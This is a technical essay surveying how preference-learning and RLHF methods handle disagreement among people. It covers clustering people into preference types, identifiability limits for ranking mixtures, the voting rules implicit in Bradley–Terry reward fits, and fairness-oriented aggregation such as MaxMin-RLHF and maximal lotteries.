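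Suppose one household buys four loaves and one bottle of milk when a loaf costs 2 and a bottle costs 1. It spends 9, though one loaf and four bottles would have cost 6. Another household buys one loaf and four bottles when the prices are reversed. It also spends 9, though the first household's basket would have cost 6. Each household is consistent on its own, but their pooled purchases violate GARP. If each had instead faced the lower price for its favorite good, neither could have bought the other's basket for what it spent, and the pooled purchases would have satisfied GARP despite the same difference in taste.

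Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, looked for bounds on the smallest number of groups needed for a single utility function to explain all the purchases within each group. In data on milk purchases by 500 Danish households, no single utility function could explain the choices of more than two thirds of the households.

A count like this treats a type with one household the same as a type with three hundred. Seror (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Approach to Heterogeneity Analysis*, therefore replaced it with a similarity score for every pair of households. The procedure has four steps:

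1. Draw one purchase at random from each household's record.
2. Find the largest set of households whose drawn purchases jointly satisfy GARP, and make it a group.
3. Repeat with the remaining households until everyone is in a group.
4. Start again with a new draw, and record how often each pair ends up together.

Finding the largest consistent set is NP-hard, so for larger samples Seror used a faster sequential procedure. It sorted 480 American households into groups based on their purchases in 379 food categories at four supermarkets over 26 months. Two households were compatible in about 99% of draws, but the average pair was placed in the same group in only 37% of draws. Households that are compatible in pairs can therefore conflict in larger groups.

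In Seror's simulations with one purchase per person, two shoppers with identical preferences landed in the same group only about 56% of the time, because conflicts with other people separated them, while shoppers who bought at random were together 43% of the time on average. The 37% figure therefore doesn't mean that 37% of pairs share their preferences. More data per person helps a great deal. With one purchase each, simulated shoppers of the same type were only 1.07 times as likely to be grouped together as shoppers of different types, but with 25 purchases each they were over 500 times as likely.

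The grouping rule also matters. When Seror compared four rules, their similarity scores for individual pairs of people had correlations of only 0.73 to 0.80. Some of this disagreement comes from the people who chose C, who can be placed in either group without conflict.

The smallest number of groups also understates how much people differ, since two people share a group whenever their choices could have come from one objective. In *How different are we?*, Surana (2025) instead bounds this difference by counting the pairs of options that two people rank in opposite orders. Someone who strictly prefers A must rank the three answers A, C, B, and someone who strictly prefers B must rank them B, C, A, so they disagree on all three pairs. Someone who strictly prefers C could rank either A or B second, so they disagree with the first person on one or two pairs, and asking them to choose between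 A and B would settle which.

### Alternating between groups and objectives

In the set-based approach, a single mistake can create a new group. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) presents a probabilistic version that tolerates mistakes. The developer chooses the number of groups, K. The learner starts with a random objective θⱼ and a share ρⱼ of the data for each group, then alternates between two steps.

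The assignment step computes the probability that trajectory i, one recorded run of behavior, belongs to group j:

zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ·P(trajectory i | θⱼ) / (sum of the same product over all groups).

The refitting step sets each ρⱼ to the average of zᵢⱼ over all trajectories and refits each θⱼ by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, weighting trajectory i by zᵢⱼ. Statisticians call this alternation expectation–maximization.

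We can follow one round with the nine people, treating each choice as a trajectory. Suppose people choose by the Boltzmann-rational model, with scores multiplied by 10 before exponentiation, and the learner starts with two equal groups at t = 0.8 and t = 0.2. At t = 0.8 a person picks A 88% of the time, C 12% and B 0.2%, and at t = 0.2 the figures for A and B are swapped. So people who chose A belong to the first group with probability 99.8%, people who chose B belong to the second with the same probability, and each person who chose C is equally likely to belong to either. Refitting gives the first group 56% of the people. It also moves the objectives to about 0.74 and 0.28, closer to the middle, because each group now includes half the weight of the people who chose C.

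The alternation never makes the fit worse, but it can stop at a poor solution. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) found that some of these solutions explain the data well but get the objectives wrong. To address this, they first clustered the trajectories by their features and started the alternation from those clusters. They proved that this starting point is nearly optimal if the groups behave differently enough. They also used the method to find distinct driving styles in taxi routes.

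### Letting the data choose the number of groups

Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, avoid fixing the number of groups in advance by using a Dirichlet process, a probability model with no upper limit on that number. The learner repeatedly updates each trajectory's group. Before considering the trajectory itself, it gives each existing group a weight equal to the number of other trajectories in it, and gives a new group a weight of α, which the developer sets. It then accounts for how well each candidate objective explains the trajectory.

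The developer still influences the number of groups through α. With α = 1, the expected number of groups before any behavior is observed is about 2.8 for nine trajectories and about 7.5 for a thousand. Enough data can override this expectation, but one choice per person is too little to change it much. The weights are higher for larger groups, so a person who fits two groups equally well will usually go to the larger one.

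Choi and Kim tested their method on simulated highway driving with three drivers. The table shows the average regret of the learned behavior under each driver's true objective, so lower is better.

| Method | Average regret | Groups found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A separate objective for each trajectory | 0.52 | – |
| Alternation with at most 3 groups | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| Alternation with at most 6 groups | 0.89 | 3.1 |
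| Dirichlet process | 0.36 | 3.1 |

The alternating method did worst when its limit on the number of groups matched the true number, probably because it merged two drivers early on and then had no spare group for separating them. Even when allowed six groups, it did worse than learning from each trajectory separately, so grouping people badly can be worse than not grouping them. In a grid world with three objectives, both grouping methods needed several trajectories per objective before they did better than learning from each trajectory separately.

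### When different groups predict the same data

The nine people show a deeper problem that a better algorithm wouldn't fix. In the Boltzmann-rational model above, both of these solutions reproduce the split of four, three and two:

| Group that favors A | Group that favors B | Chance that someone who chose C belongs to the group that favors A |
|---|---|---|
| 43% of people, t = 1 | 57% of people, t = 0.36 | 4% |
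| 68% of people, t = 0.67 | 32% of people, t = 0 | 97% |

There are many solutions in between because the model has three unknowns (two objectives and one share), but the split gives only two independent numbers, since the three fractions add up to one. Data from another thousand people with one choice each would make the fractions more precise but would not reduce the number of solutions, so statisticians say that the groups are not identifiable.

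*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses. Suppose half of the annotators rank them A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. If each annotator ranks only two or three of the responses, the data look the same as if the two halves held the rankings A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. In both cases, the annotators split evenly on A versus B and on C versus D, and everyone prefers A and B to C and D. Only rankings of all four responses distinguish the two cases.

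They state a general limit for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer rankings. In this model a person picks a favorite from the whole list, then a favorite from the rest, and so on, with higher-scoring responses more likely at each step. A mixture of k such models is not identifiable from rankings of m responses when

m ≤ 2k − 1.

Two groups need rankings of at least four responses, and three groups need at least six. Pairwise comparisons rank only two responses (m = 2), so they are insufficient for more than one group.

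This limit describes the worst case. The proof gives one response a different score in every group and ties all the others, so a ranking shows only where that one response lands. Real scores are unlikely to follow this pattern. As Fang and colleagues explain, strict identifiability requires a unique solution for all possible scores, whereas generic identifiability allows exceptions that randomly drawn scores would hit with probability zero. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models is generically identifiable. The learner still needs comparisons that cover enough responses. Four responses give six pairwise win rates, too few for the seven unknowns, while five give ten win rates for nine unknowns. A dataset with two responses per prompt can meet this requirement only through features that different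 prompts share.

Identifiable groups may still be hard to find. In a simulation, Li and colleagues represented each response as a list of numbers, one for each group, and each group ranked responses by its own number. They then trained a small language model to recover the groups. With pairwise comparisons and three or four groups, the model assigned comparisons to groups no better than chance. Raising the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 100,000 didn't help, but using longer rankings did.

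Some of this failure was unavoidable, because a single comparison reveals little about who made it. If the groups' numbers are independent, even a learner that knew all the groups in advance would assign only about 58% of comparisons correctly with three groups and 47% with four. Those figures are still well above chance (33% and 25%), so the model also failed to find the groups. Since the two-group theorem doesn't cover these cases, the experiment can't show whether a better method would have succeeded.

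MoPLEx lengthens short rankings by having a language model write extra responses and placing them all below the ones people ranked. Li and colleagues prove that rankings over the larger set can identify the groups, but their proof relies on how often each extra response is ranked first, and in the lengthened data none of them ever is. The extra responses add no human judgments, so they can't show how the groups differ.

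The method still did well in tests. On UltraFeedback, where each of four "groups" is a criterion such as honesty or helpfulness, it assigned 71% of rankings to the right criterion, compared with about 27% for mixtures of Bradley–Terry models. Li and colleagues kept only items whose rankings differed between criteria, which makes the groups easier to separate. Without the extra responses, the method's accuracy at predicting which response ranks higher fell only from 75% to 71%, so most of its lead over the older mixtures does not come from those responses.

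On a second dataset, Persona, it assigned 57% of pairwise comparisons to the right one of 12 user profiles, which is suspiciously high. If all 12 profiles had judged the same pairs equally often, no method could exceed 2 in 12, or 17%, because a comparison has only two possible outcomes and the learner can match each outcome to only one profile. Most of the accuracy must therefore come from differences in the prompts or responses paired with each profile, rather than from the preferences themselves.

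### Knowing who made each judgment

Most of these methods group trajectories or rankings rather than people. Choi and Kim assume no information about who produced each trajectory, and Li and colleagues assign each ranking separately. If the data identify who made each judgment, a learner can multiply the probabilities of all of one person's judgments before assigning that person to a group.

Asking each person more than one question can remove ambiguities that asking more people wouldn't. In the example with four responses, one person's answers to two questions, A or B and C or D, are enough to tell the two populations apart. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers C to D in the true population, but prefers D to C in the alternative. A full ranking of four responses also works because it gives six comparisons known to come from the same person.

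When people answer with some noise, finding two groups takes at least three answers per person. Suppose everyone answers the same yes-or-no questions, and each group has its own rate of "yes" on each question. With two questions, the frequencies of the four possible answer patterns give three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: four rates and the size of one group. With three questions, there are seven numbers and seven unknowns. Three questions are enough except in special cases, such as when both groups have the same rate of "yes" on one question.

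It takes more answers to place each person in the right group than to find the groups. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and in every pair of responses each group scores a different one a point higher, so that each person picks their own group's favorite 73% of the time. A learner that is given both groups' scores in advance will misplace 27% of people after one answer from each person, 12% after five, and just under 5% after eleven.

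This assumes that every question divides the groups. If only one in four does, getting eleven useful answers takes about 44 questions. The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment, so by this rough standard only Community Alignment has enough data per person. People whose objective lies between two groups would take more questions to place, and perhaps shouldn't be placed at all.

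Linking someone's judgments also assumes that they pursue the same objective throughout. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to get to the store safely one day and rushes to a meeting on another. In *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020), people sorting onions sometimes picked them up to inspect them and sometimes just rolled them, which is faster but less accurate. Putting all of one person's behavior in a single group would mix the two methods. A learner can instead place the person in a separate group for each kind of situation, but then it needs enough judgments from each.

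Without links between judgments, the learner has to know something about the groups in advance. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) gives exact conditions under which overall choice frequencies identify groups when the analyst has some qualitative knowledge of how each group behaves. The groups have to behave differently enough from one another. This approach is reasonable when theory describes the groups, but it can't discover groups that nobody expected.

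### Learning a society's values

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, assign people rather than trajectories to groups. Each person compares courses of action overall and separately for each value, such as safety or comfort. The learner fits one scoring rule for each value, shared by all groups, and a set of value weights for each group. It repeatedly moves each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall comparisons, refits, and collects more comparisons of candidate behavior. Finally, it learns a policy for each group.

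The method was tested on two simulated societies. The first had 15 firefighters, who among them had five different sets of weights on professionalism and on saving lives at all costs. The method found four groups in eight of ten runs and all five in the other two. On new comparisons, the group objectives matched the firefighters' overall preferences about 97% of the time. The second society had 28 drivers with 14 different sets of weights on three values. The method found only four to six groups but still matched 91% of preferences. A few groups can therefore predict choices well even when there are far more real types, so high accuracy is not evidence that the method has found the right number of groups.

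The method needs a lot of data. In the firefighter test, each simulated person first supplied 100 overall comparisons and 100 for each of the two values, and the learner then collected more. The method also assumes that people nearly agree about what each value means and differ only in how much it matters to them. If annotators understand "helpful" differently, the learner might treat a difference in meaning as a difference in priorities.

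Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report cases in which two groups had different weights but the same learned policy. A developer who cares only about what the system does could merge such groups, though their policies might differ in a new environment.

### Placing someone new

A system that has learned its groups still has to decide what to do for a new person. Personal characteristics may not help much, since they explained very little of the variation in PluriHarms. In an analysis of 300 of the supermarket households, Seror found that small families resembled one another more than average, but most of the results for income and education depended too heavily on the grouping rule to be trusted. So the system will usually have to observe the person or ask them.

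Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that a new trajectory belongs to each group, then act on the probability-weighted average of the groups' objectives. If the groups are correct, this gives the highest expected reward. Suppose the groups are at t = 0.8 and t = 0.2, and a new person chooses C. Both groups are equally likely, so the average is t = 0.5 and the system shows C, which neither group likes best but which is sensible for someone who just chose it.

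A question that separates the groups more sharply can lead to a worse result. In the same model, a person at t = 0.8 prefers A to B 99.8% of the time and a person at t = 0.2 almost never does, so asking "A or B?" separates these two groups almost perfectly. But someone at t = 0.5 likes the two equally and answers at random. After either answer, the system wrongly assigns this person to one of the two groups with 99.8% probability. It then shows A or B, worth 0.5 to this person, when C would have been worth 0.6. Including C among the options would be safer.

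Choi and Kim allow for a new person who fits none of the groups. After M trajectories, the prior probability that the next one has a new objective is α/(α + M), which is 10% after nine trajectories with α = 1. It shrinks as the data grow, so a newcomer with unusual preferences needs to supply more evidence when the system already has data from thousands of people.

Once a system has placed someone in a group, it can give them the response that group prefers. That works for a chatbot that answers one user at a time, but not for a company that has to set one default response, or one rule about which requests to refuse, for everyone. Among the nine people, more rank A first than any other answer, while C is the only answer that nobody ranks last, and the developer still needs a rule for choosing between them.

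## Combining people's objectives by a voting rule

A developer who needs one default answer for the nine people can put the choice to a vote. Under plurality, the answer with the most first choices wins, so A wins with four. The Borda count gives an answer one point each time a person ranks it above another answer, so second choices matter too.

Everyone who strictly prefers A = (1, 0) or B = (0, 1) ranks C = (0.6, 0.6) second, so the only open question is how the two people who chose C rank A and B. If they split, the votes are:

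| | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 4 | – | 3 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 6 | – | 11 |

C beats both of the others and wins the Borda count. How the last two people rank A and B doesn't change this, because C has 11 points, while A can have at most 10 and B at most 8.

### The voting rule inside a pooled fit

Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model to everyone's comparisons are running a Borda count, whether or not they mean to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores rank the options in Borda order. The argument is short. Let p(a, b) be the share of people who prefer a to b, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). At the best fit, a small change in r(a) can't reduce the loss, and setting the derivative to zero gives

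sum over b ≠ a of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b ≠ a of p(a, b).

The right side is option a's Borda count divided by the number of people. The left side is the total the model predicts. Adding ½ to both sides, as if a had also been compared with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of r(a) for every option. So one option has a higher score than another exactly when it has more Borda points.

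For the nine people, the fit scores C at 0.30, A at 0 and B at −0.30. It predicts that C beats A 57.5% of the time, but the true figure is 55.6%. The model can't match all three win rates, but it matches the sum of each answer's win rates.

The theorem assumes that every pair of options is equally likely to be compared, that data is unlimited, and that the model can give each option any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite without changing the order of the options. None of the three conditions fully holds for real reward models.

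Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use a small example to argue that Borda is a poor rule for this purpose. Two people rank three colors in the order red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. A majority ranks blue first, but red wins the Borda count with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. They find this counterintuitive. I think that depends on the stakes, because red is everybody's first or second choice, while two of the five put blue last. However, red wins only because green is on the list. Without green, blue beats red 3–2.

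A pooled fit may still follow majorities in practice. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why the usual method works well despite failing so many tests from voting theory. Dong and colleagues summarize the condition behind its result as one judge per pair, which makes every recorded win rate 0 or 1. If the recorded results contain no cycle, the top option has beaten all the others, the next has beaten all but the top one, and so on, so the Borda order agrees with every recorded result.

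But each "majority" here consists of one person. If a developer picks one of the nine people at random to judge each pair, C wins both its comparisons 37% of the time, A wins both of its comparisons 25% of the time, and B does so 15% of the time. The other 23% of the time, the three judgments form a cycle. The model fits the labels closely, but the labels are a small sample of what people think. When many prompts share features, the model averages over these single judgments, so the relevant win rates are again between 0 and 1.

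### Copies, recruits and false answers

A Borda count depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose the developer adds the slightly less thorough version of A from before, with features (0.9, 0). All nine people prefer A to this version, so A gains nine points. C gains only five if the people who chose A also prefer this version to C, as they do when their t is above 2/3. A now has 18 points and C has 16, so A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

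Language models often produce near-copies of the same response. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats a point from Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a model has a vast space of possible outputs and changes as people judge it. If most sampled responses resemble A, the sampling can determine which answer wins. A rule that simply selects the answer that beats each of the others would still choose C here. Another remedy is to keep the pooled fit but reweight its Bradley–Terry loss. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, cite a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that a suitable reweighting makes the loss robust to copies.

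Who votes matters as much as which options they vote on. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions it less. This helps the majority a little but does much more harm to the students who need the grant. If three more people who agree with those who chose A joined the nine, A would have 15 points and C 14. Weighting people to match a target population corrects a skewed sample, but somebody first has to decide which population counts. For a chatbot, it isn't obvious whether that is its users, its paying customers or everyone its answers affect.

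Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can also gain by answering falsely. Suppose both people who chose C rank A second, so that C has 11 points, A has 10 and B has 6. If two of the four people who chose A pretend to like C least, C drops to 9, B rises to 8, and A wins. But if all four do it, A and B tie at 10, and the four risk getting B, the answer they like least.

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that every deterministic rule that can choose among three or more options gives someone a reason to lie in some situation, unless one person always decides the outcome. The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order. When people differ along one dimension, as here, a developer could ask for each person's t and use the median, which is the fifth-highest value and belongs to someone who chose C. A false report can only move the median away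 from the true value of the person who makes it, so nobody gains by lying. No equally simple rule exists when there are hundreds of features. Paid annotators who never see the trained model have little reason to lie, but users who vote on a product they rely on might do so, and so might an organized campaign.

### Changing the loss changes the rule

The Borda result comes from the shape of the Bradley–Terry loss. Two other classical rules, Copeland and Kemeny, correspond to different losses. The Copeland rule ranks options by how many others they beat by a majority, and the Kemeny rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes.

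| What the fit minimizes | Voting rule | Winner, nine people | Winner, five people and three colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss on each person's comparisons | Borda | C | Red |
| Bradley–Terry loss on the majority result for each pair | Copeland | C | Blue |
| Number of comparisons that the scores get wrong | Kemeny | C | Blue |

The second row follows from the derivation above. If the data contain only majority results, each win rate is 0 or 1, so an option's total is the number of opponents it beats. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, credit this modification to Xiao and colleagues. The modification requires several judgments of each pair.

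*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes smooth losses that ordinary training can minimize one comparison at a time, to make the choice of voting rule explicit. Its "soft Copeland" loss replaces the score difference Δ with a function s(Δ) that levels off at both ends, so a large difference counts little more than a moderate one. A small penalty λΔ²/2 keeps the scores finite.

I doubt that this loss implements Copeland. An and colleagues prove that it favors the majority's choice for a single pair, but they say the Bradley–Terry loss does that too. Their second theorem counts wins according to the learned scores, and it doesn't show that those scores agree with people's majorities. With several options, the expected loss weights each pair by the size of its majority, which Copeland does not use. If λ is large, the differences between scores are small, s is nearly linear,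 and the scores that minimize the loss rank the options in Borda order. As λ shrinks, the differences grow until s levels off, and the fit then minimizes the total weight of the majorities it contradicts, which is the Kemeny rule. So the method moves between Borda and Kemeny, which are both respectable rules, but it does not implement the Copeland rule it is named after.

### Averages and intensities

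All these rules count how many people prefer one option to another and ignore how strongly they prefer it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, instead target the population's average objective and show how far a pooled fit can miss it. Suppose 70% of people prefer a new option to the status quo by 1 point and 30% dislike it by 3 points. The average is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so people are better off on average without the new option. But a randomly chosen person picks it about 53% of the time, so the pooled fit scores it higher than the status quo, and would do so even if the 30% disliked it by 100 points.

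When objectives are weighted sums of features and feature differences are normally distributed, Aouad and colleagues show that the fitted weights are proportional to a weighted average of people's weight vectors β, in which each person counts in proportion to how unpredictable their choices are. The formula implies that people who care strongly get about one full vote each, however strongly they care, although Aouad and colleagues conclude that those who care most are ignored in the limit. As β gets longer, a person's weight in the average shrinks in inverse proportion to its length, so their influence, which is the product of the two, levels off. If the feature differences have unit variance, a person's influence is 0.21 when their β has length 1, 0.39 at length 10, and 0.40 at length 100.

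Their remedy, the sign estimator, chooses the objective that gets the fewest comparisons wrong. It minimizes the Kemeny loss from the table, but with a different justification. Suppose people's objectives are spread symmetrically around the average, so that every deviation is as common as its opposite. Then the deviations cancel in each comparison, and the majority prefers x to y exactly when x scores higher on average. Under this assumption and some conditions on the data, the estimator recovers the direction of the average weights with an error that shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

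Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated personas calibrated to real people, without imposing symmetry. The angle between the learned and true average weights fell from 63° to 41°, which is still large, and disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12% to 8%. The estimator also can't help in the example that motivates it, because the 70% and the 30% are far from symmetric. The majority of choices still favor the new option, so the estimator would pick it too.

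Like adding up slack, averaging also depends on a common scale for everyone's scores. Suppose the nine people are at t = 0.8, 0.2 or 0.5, according to whether they chose A, B or C. Their scores add up to 5.4 for C, 4.8 for A and 4.2 for B. Multiplying the scores of the three people who chose B by four changes none of their choices, but the totals become 11.4 for B, 10.8 for C and 6.6 for A, so B wins. Aouad and colleagues can determine the scale only because they assume that everyone's choices contain the same amount of random noise, which makes it impossible to distinguish someone who answers carefully from someone who cares a great deal.

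### Axioms for a single objective

If no scale is trustworthy, a developer can use only rankings and ask which voting rule has the best properties. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe the classic obstacle, Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951. Arrow wanted a rule that works for any set of individual rankings, returns a complete and consistent ranking, follows unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two. With three or more options, a rule can meet all four conditions only by always copying the same person's ranking. The Borda count violates the last condition, as the example with the copy of A showed.

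Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, ask a narrower question, about rules that must return a weighted sum of features. They focus on two axioms:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers x to y, x gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority preferences form a ranking that some weighted sum can produce, the rule returns that ranking.

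A Borda count satisfies the first. A Bradley–Terry fit can fail it when each score has to be a weighted sum of the response's features. Take three responses with these amounts of thoroughness and readability: D = (0, 6), E = (3, 2) and F = (4, 0). Two thirds of the annotators care only about thoroughness and one third only about readability, so F beats both E and D, and E beats D, each with two thirds of the votes. The best-fitting weights are about −0.47 on thoroughness and −0.47 on readability. They reproduce the Borda order because readability falls by more than thoroughness rises from D to E and from E to F. But since both weights are negative, a response that is better on both features gets a lower score, even though every annotator would prefer it.

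Adding such a response to the training data doesn't necessarily help. If a fourth response is only slightly better than D on both features, the weights become about −0.19 and −0.27, and the new response still scores below D. The two responses in this unanimous comparison are nearly identical, so ranking them wrongly barely increases the loss. Ge and colleagues prove that a class of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, fails both axioms in this way.

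Requiring nonnegative weights, as in the running example, would prevent this particular failure, but we rarely know whether higher values of a neural network's features are better. The general condition is that the learned weights must be a weighted sum of the individual people's weights, with no negative coefficients. By Farkas' lemma, this is exactly what Pareto optimality requires if it has to hold for every possible response and people agree about at least some of them. For the nine people, it means only that t must lie between the lowest and highest individual values. A, B or C could still win, so Pareto optimality doesn't settle the disagreement.

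Majority results alone can't fix the problem. Ge and colleagues show that minimizing a loss on majority results satisfies pairwise majority consistency. But they also show that any rule that uses only majority results sometimes violates Pareto optimality when it has to return a weighted sum. Even the Kemeny rule violates Pareto optimality when restricted to weighted sums, although An and colleagues list this restricted version as satisfying it.

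Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, fills a ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that some weighted sum could put there while agreeing with the places already filled and with all unanimous preferences, and it picks the one with the highest Copeland score. A linear program checks each candidate. In the example with nine people, C beats both other answers, A beats one and B beats none. Some weights rank C first, and some of those rank A second, so the rule returns a t between 0.5 and 0.6. The rule satisfies both axioms, and raising the winner in someone's ranking never makes it lose. These guarantees cover only the answers on the list, and values of t that agree about A, B and C may disagree about a new answer.

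### Better models or better data

The failures come from forcing scores into a weighted sum, but a more flexible model doesn't always prevent them. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomials of any fixed degree, some dataset makes the fit violate both axioms. For networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights, they prove that some dataset makes the fit violate Pareto optimality. Their construction for polynomials of degree k uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, so the dataset becomes more elaborate as the model gets richer, growing from four responses for weighted sums to 112 for degree ten. The theorem doesn't establish how often real data are like this.

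All three comparisons among D, E and F trade thoroughness against readability, so the fit has to extrapolate to cases where both improve. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that if comparisons cover all directions in feature space equally and all have the same length, a convex loss such as Bradley–Terry satisfies Pareto optimality. With such symmetric data, each person's loss depends only on the length of the learned weights and their angle to that person's own weights, so weights that violate a unanimous preference can always be rotated closer to everyone's weights at once. Covering all directions isn't sufficient if the lengths vary.

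Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling. For the directions, Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones, but they don't prove that any practical scheme works. In an earlier abstract, they claimed that uniform data would recover "the axiomatic guarantees" in general, and Dong and colleagues describe the paper as showing that reweighting can enforce both axioms. But the current version proves that pairwise majority consistency still fails on uniform data. I also expect real datasets with hundreds of features to have very few comparisons in most directions.

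A developer may not want pairwise majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy consider two groups with different weights. On uniform data, the axiom requires the rule to adopt the first group's weights entirely if that group has 51% of the votes, and the second group's if the first has only 49%. A developer might reasonably prefer weights in between. Hollender and Kraiczy also suggest treating principles such as helpfulness and honesty as the voters, because a few principles will often be unanimous, which many annotators seldom are.

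Nasipuri and colleagues measured violations on real rankings from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups in deliberation. Five people ranked four statements on each question. A weighted-sum Bradley–Terry fit on 768 features reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Their alternative, a linear program, requires every majority preference to hold except a few that it drops to break cycles. It gives each statement its own slack so that these preferences can all hold, and penalizes the comparisons that the features alone get wrong. After the slack was discarded, the remaining weights reversed 0.4% of the unanimous preferences and 1.7% of the others.

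The comparison favors the linear program because it trains on the same majority preferences used to test it, whereas the Bradley–Terry model is fitted to the votes of all five people. Both methods were also tested on the rankings they learned from, so the percentages don't show which would do better on new statements. Still, 2.2% is a useful estimate of how often an ordinary fit overrides a unanimous panel, and it suggests that the theoretical failure occurs in practice but is uncommon.

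### Voting on whole policies

People can vote on a chatbot's responses by ranking a list of them, but a robot or a driving system chooses among infinitely many policies. In *Policy Aggregation* (2024), Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia apply voting rules to this case without comparing people's reward scales. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The achievable sets of frequencies form a polytope, and each person's reward function ranks the points in it. A policy's position in a person's ranking is the share of the polytope's volume that the person likes less than that policy. Multiplying a person's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change this share.

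In the running example, a policy is a set of probabilities for showing A, B and C, so the polytope is a triangle. For someone at t = 0.8, always showing A is the best policy and always showing B is the worst. Always showing C is better than two thirds of the policies in the triangle, because its score of 0.6 is two thirds of the way from this person's worst score, 0.2, to their best, 0.8. The same is true for someone at t = 0.2, with A and B exchanged. For someone at t = 0.5, always showing C is best. A Borda count over policies adds up, across people, the share of policies that each policy beats. C gets 4 × ⅔ + 3 × ⅔ + 2 = 6.7, while A gets 4 and B gets 3.

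Other voting rules can be adapted in the same way. Under approval voting, each person approves some top fraction of the volume, and the developer looks for a policy that as many people as possible approve. A fairness rule can require a policy that everyone ranks above some fixed share of the alternatives. Such a policy always exists if the share is at most 1/e (about 37%), because by Grünbaum's theorem, any hyperplane through a convex body's center of gravity leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side.

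The volumes depend on how the developer describes the available actions. If the system has a second action, an exact copy of A, the polytope gains a dimension, and more of its volume consists of policies that mostly show A. C is then better than only 44% of policies for someone at t = 0.8, and better than 89% for someone at t = 0.2. C still wins here, but copies are again a problem, this time because they change the volumes. The method also assumes that the learner already knows each person's reward up to scale, and a handful of choices isn't enough to learn that.

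### Protecting the worst-off group

Voting rules can leave a small group with nothing it likes. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues instead sort annotators into groups, learn a reward for each group, and train the model to maximize the expected reward of the worst-off group. With groups at t = 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, always showing C gives every group 0.6. Any other policy gives at least one group less, so this rule selects C. It could make a large difference to the applicants who need the Pell Grant, provided the learner identifies them as a separate group.

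By design, a group's size has no influence under this rule, so whoever draws the groups has great power. If a developer puts a few annotators with unusual tastes in their own group, or the developer's algorithm fits a group to the noise in their answers, those few annotators can limit what everyone else gets.

The rule also depends on scale even more directly than an average does. Suppose the learner halves the recorded scores of the people who chose B. These people now appear to get only 0.3 from C, so the rule starts to favor them, and the best policy shows B 60% of the time and C 40%. A group therefore has a reason to seem harder to please, because it then gets more of what it wants. Measuring each group's regret as a fraction of the gap between its best and worst outcomes would remove this effect, but it requires deciding that everyone's best and worst outcomes matter equally.

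### Lotteries for majority cycles

When majorities form a cycle, every option loses to some other option, so any fixed choice invites a majority to object. A lottery can avoid this. Let M(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities such that no single option has a positive expected margin against an option drawn from the lottery. For a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, the probabilities are proportional to

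x: M(y, z), y: M(z, x), z: M(x, y).

Each option's probability depends on the margin between the other two. If all three majorities are two thirds, each option has a probability of one third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries for aligning language models. The rule handles near-identical options well because they share the probability that one of them would have alone.

Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to produce responses that people would prefer to those of a rival model trained in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy note that its solution is also a maximal lottery. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the solution mixes several responses exactly when no response beats all the others. They also prove that such a winner becomes rare as the number of responses n grows. With three annotators who rank at random, the probability that one exists falls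 roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

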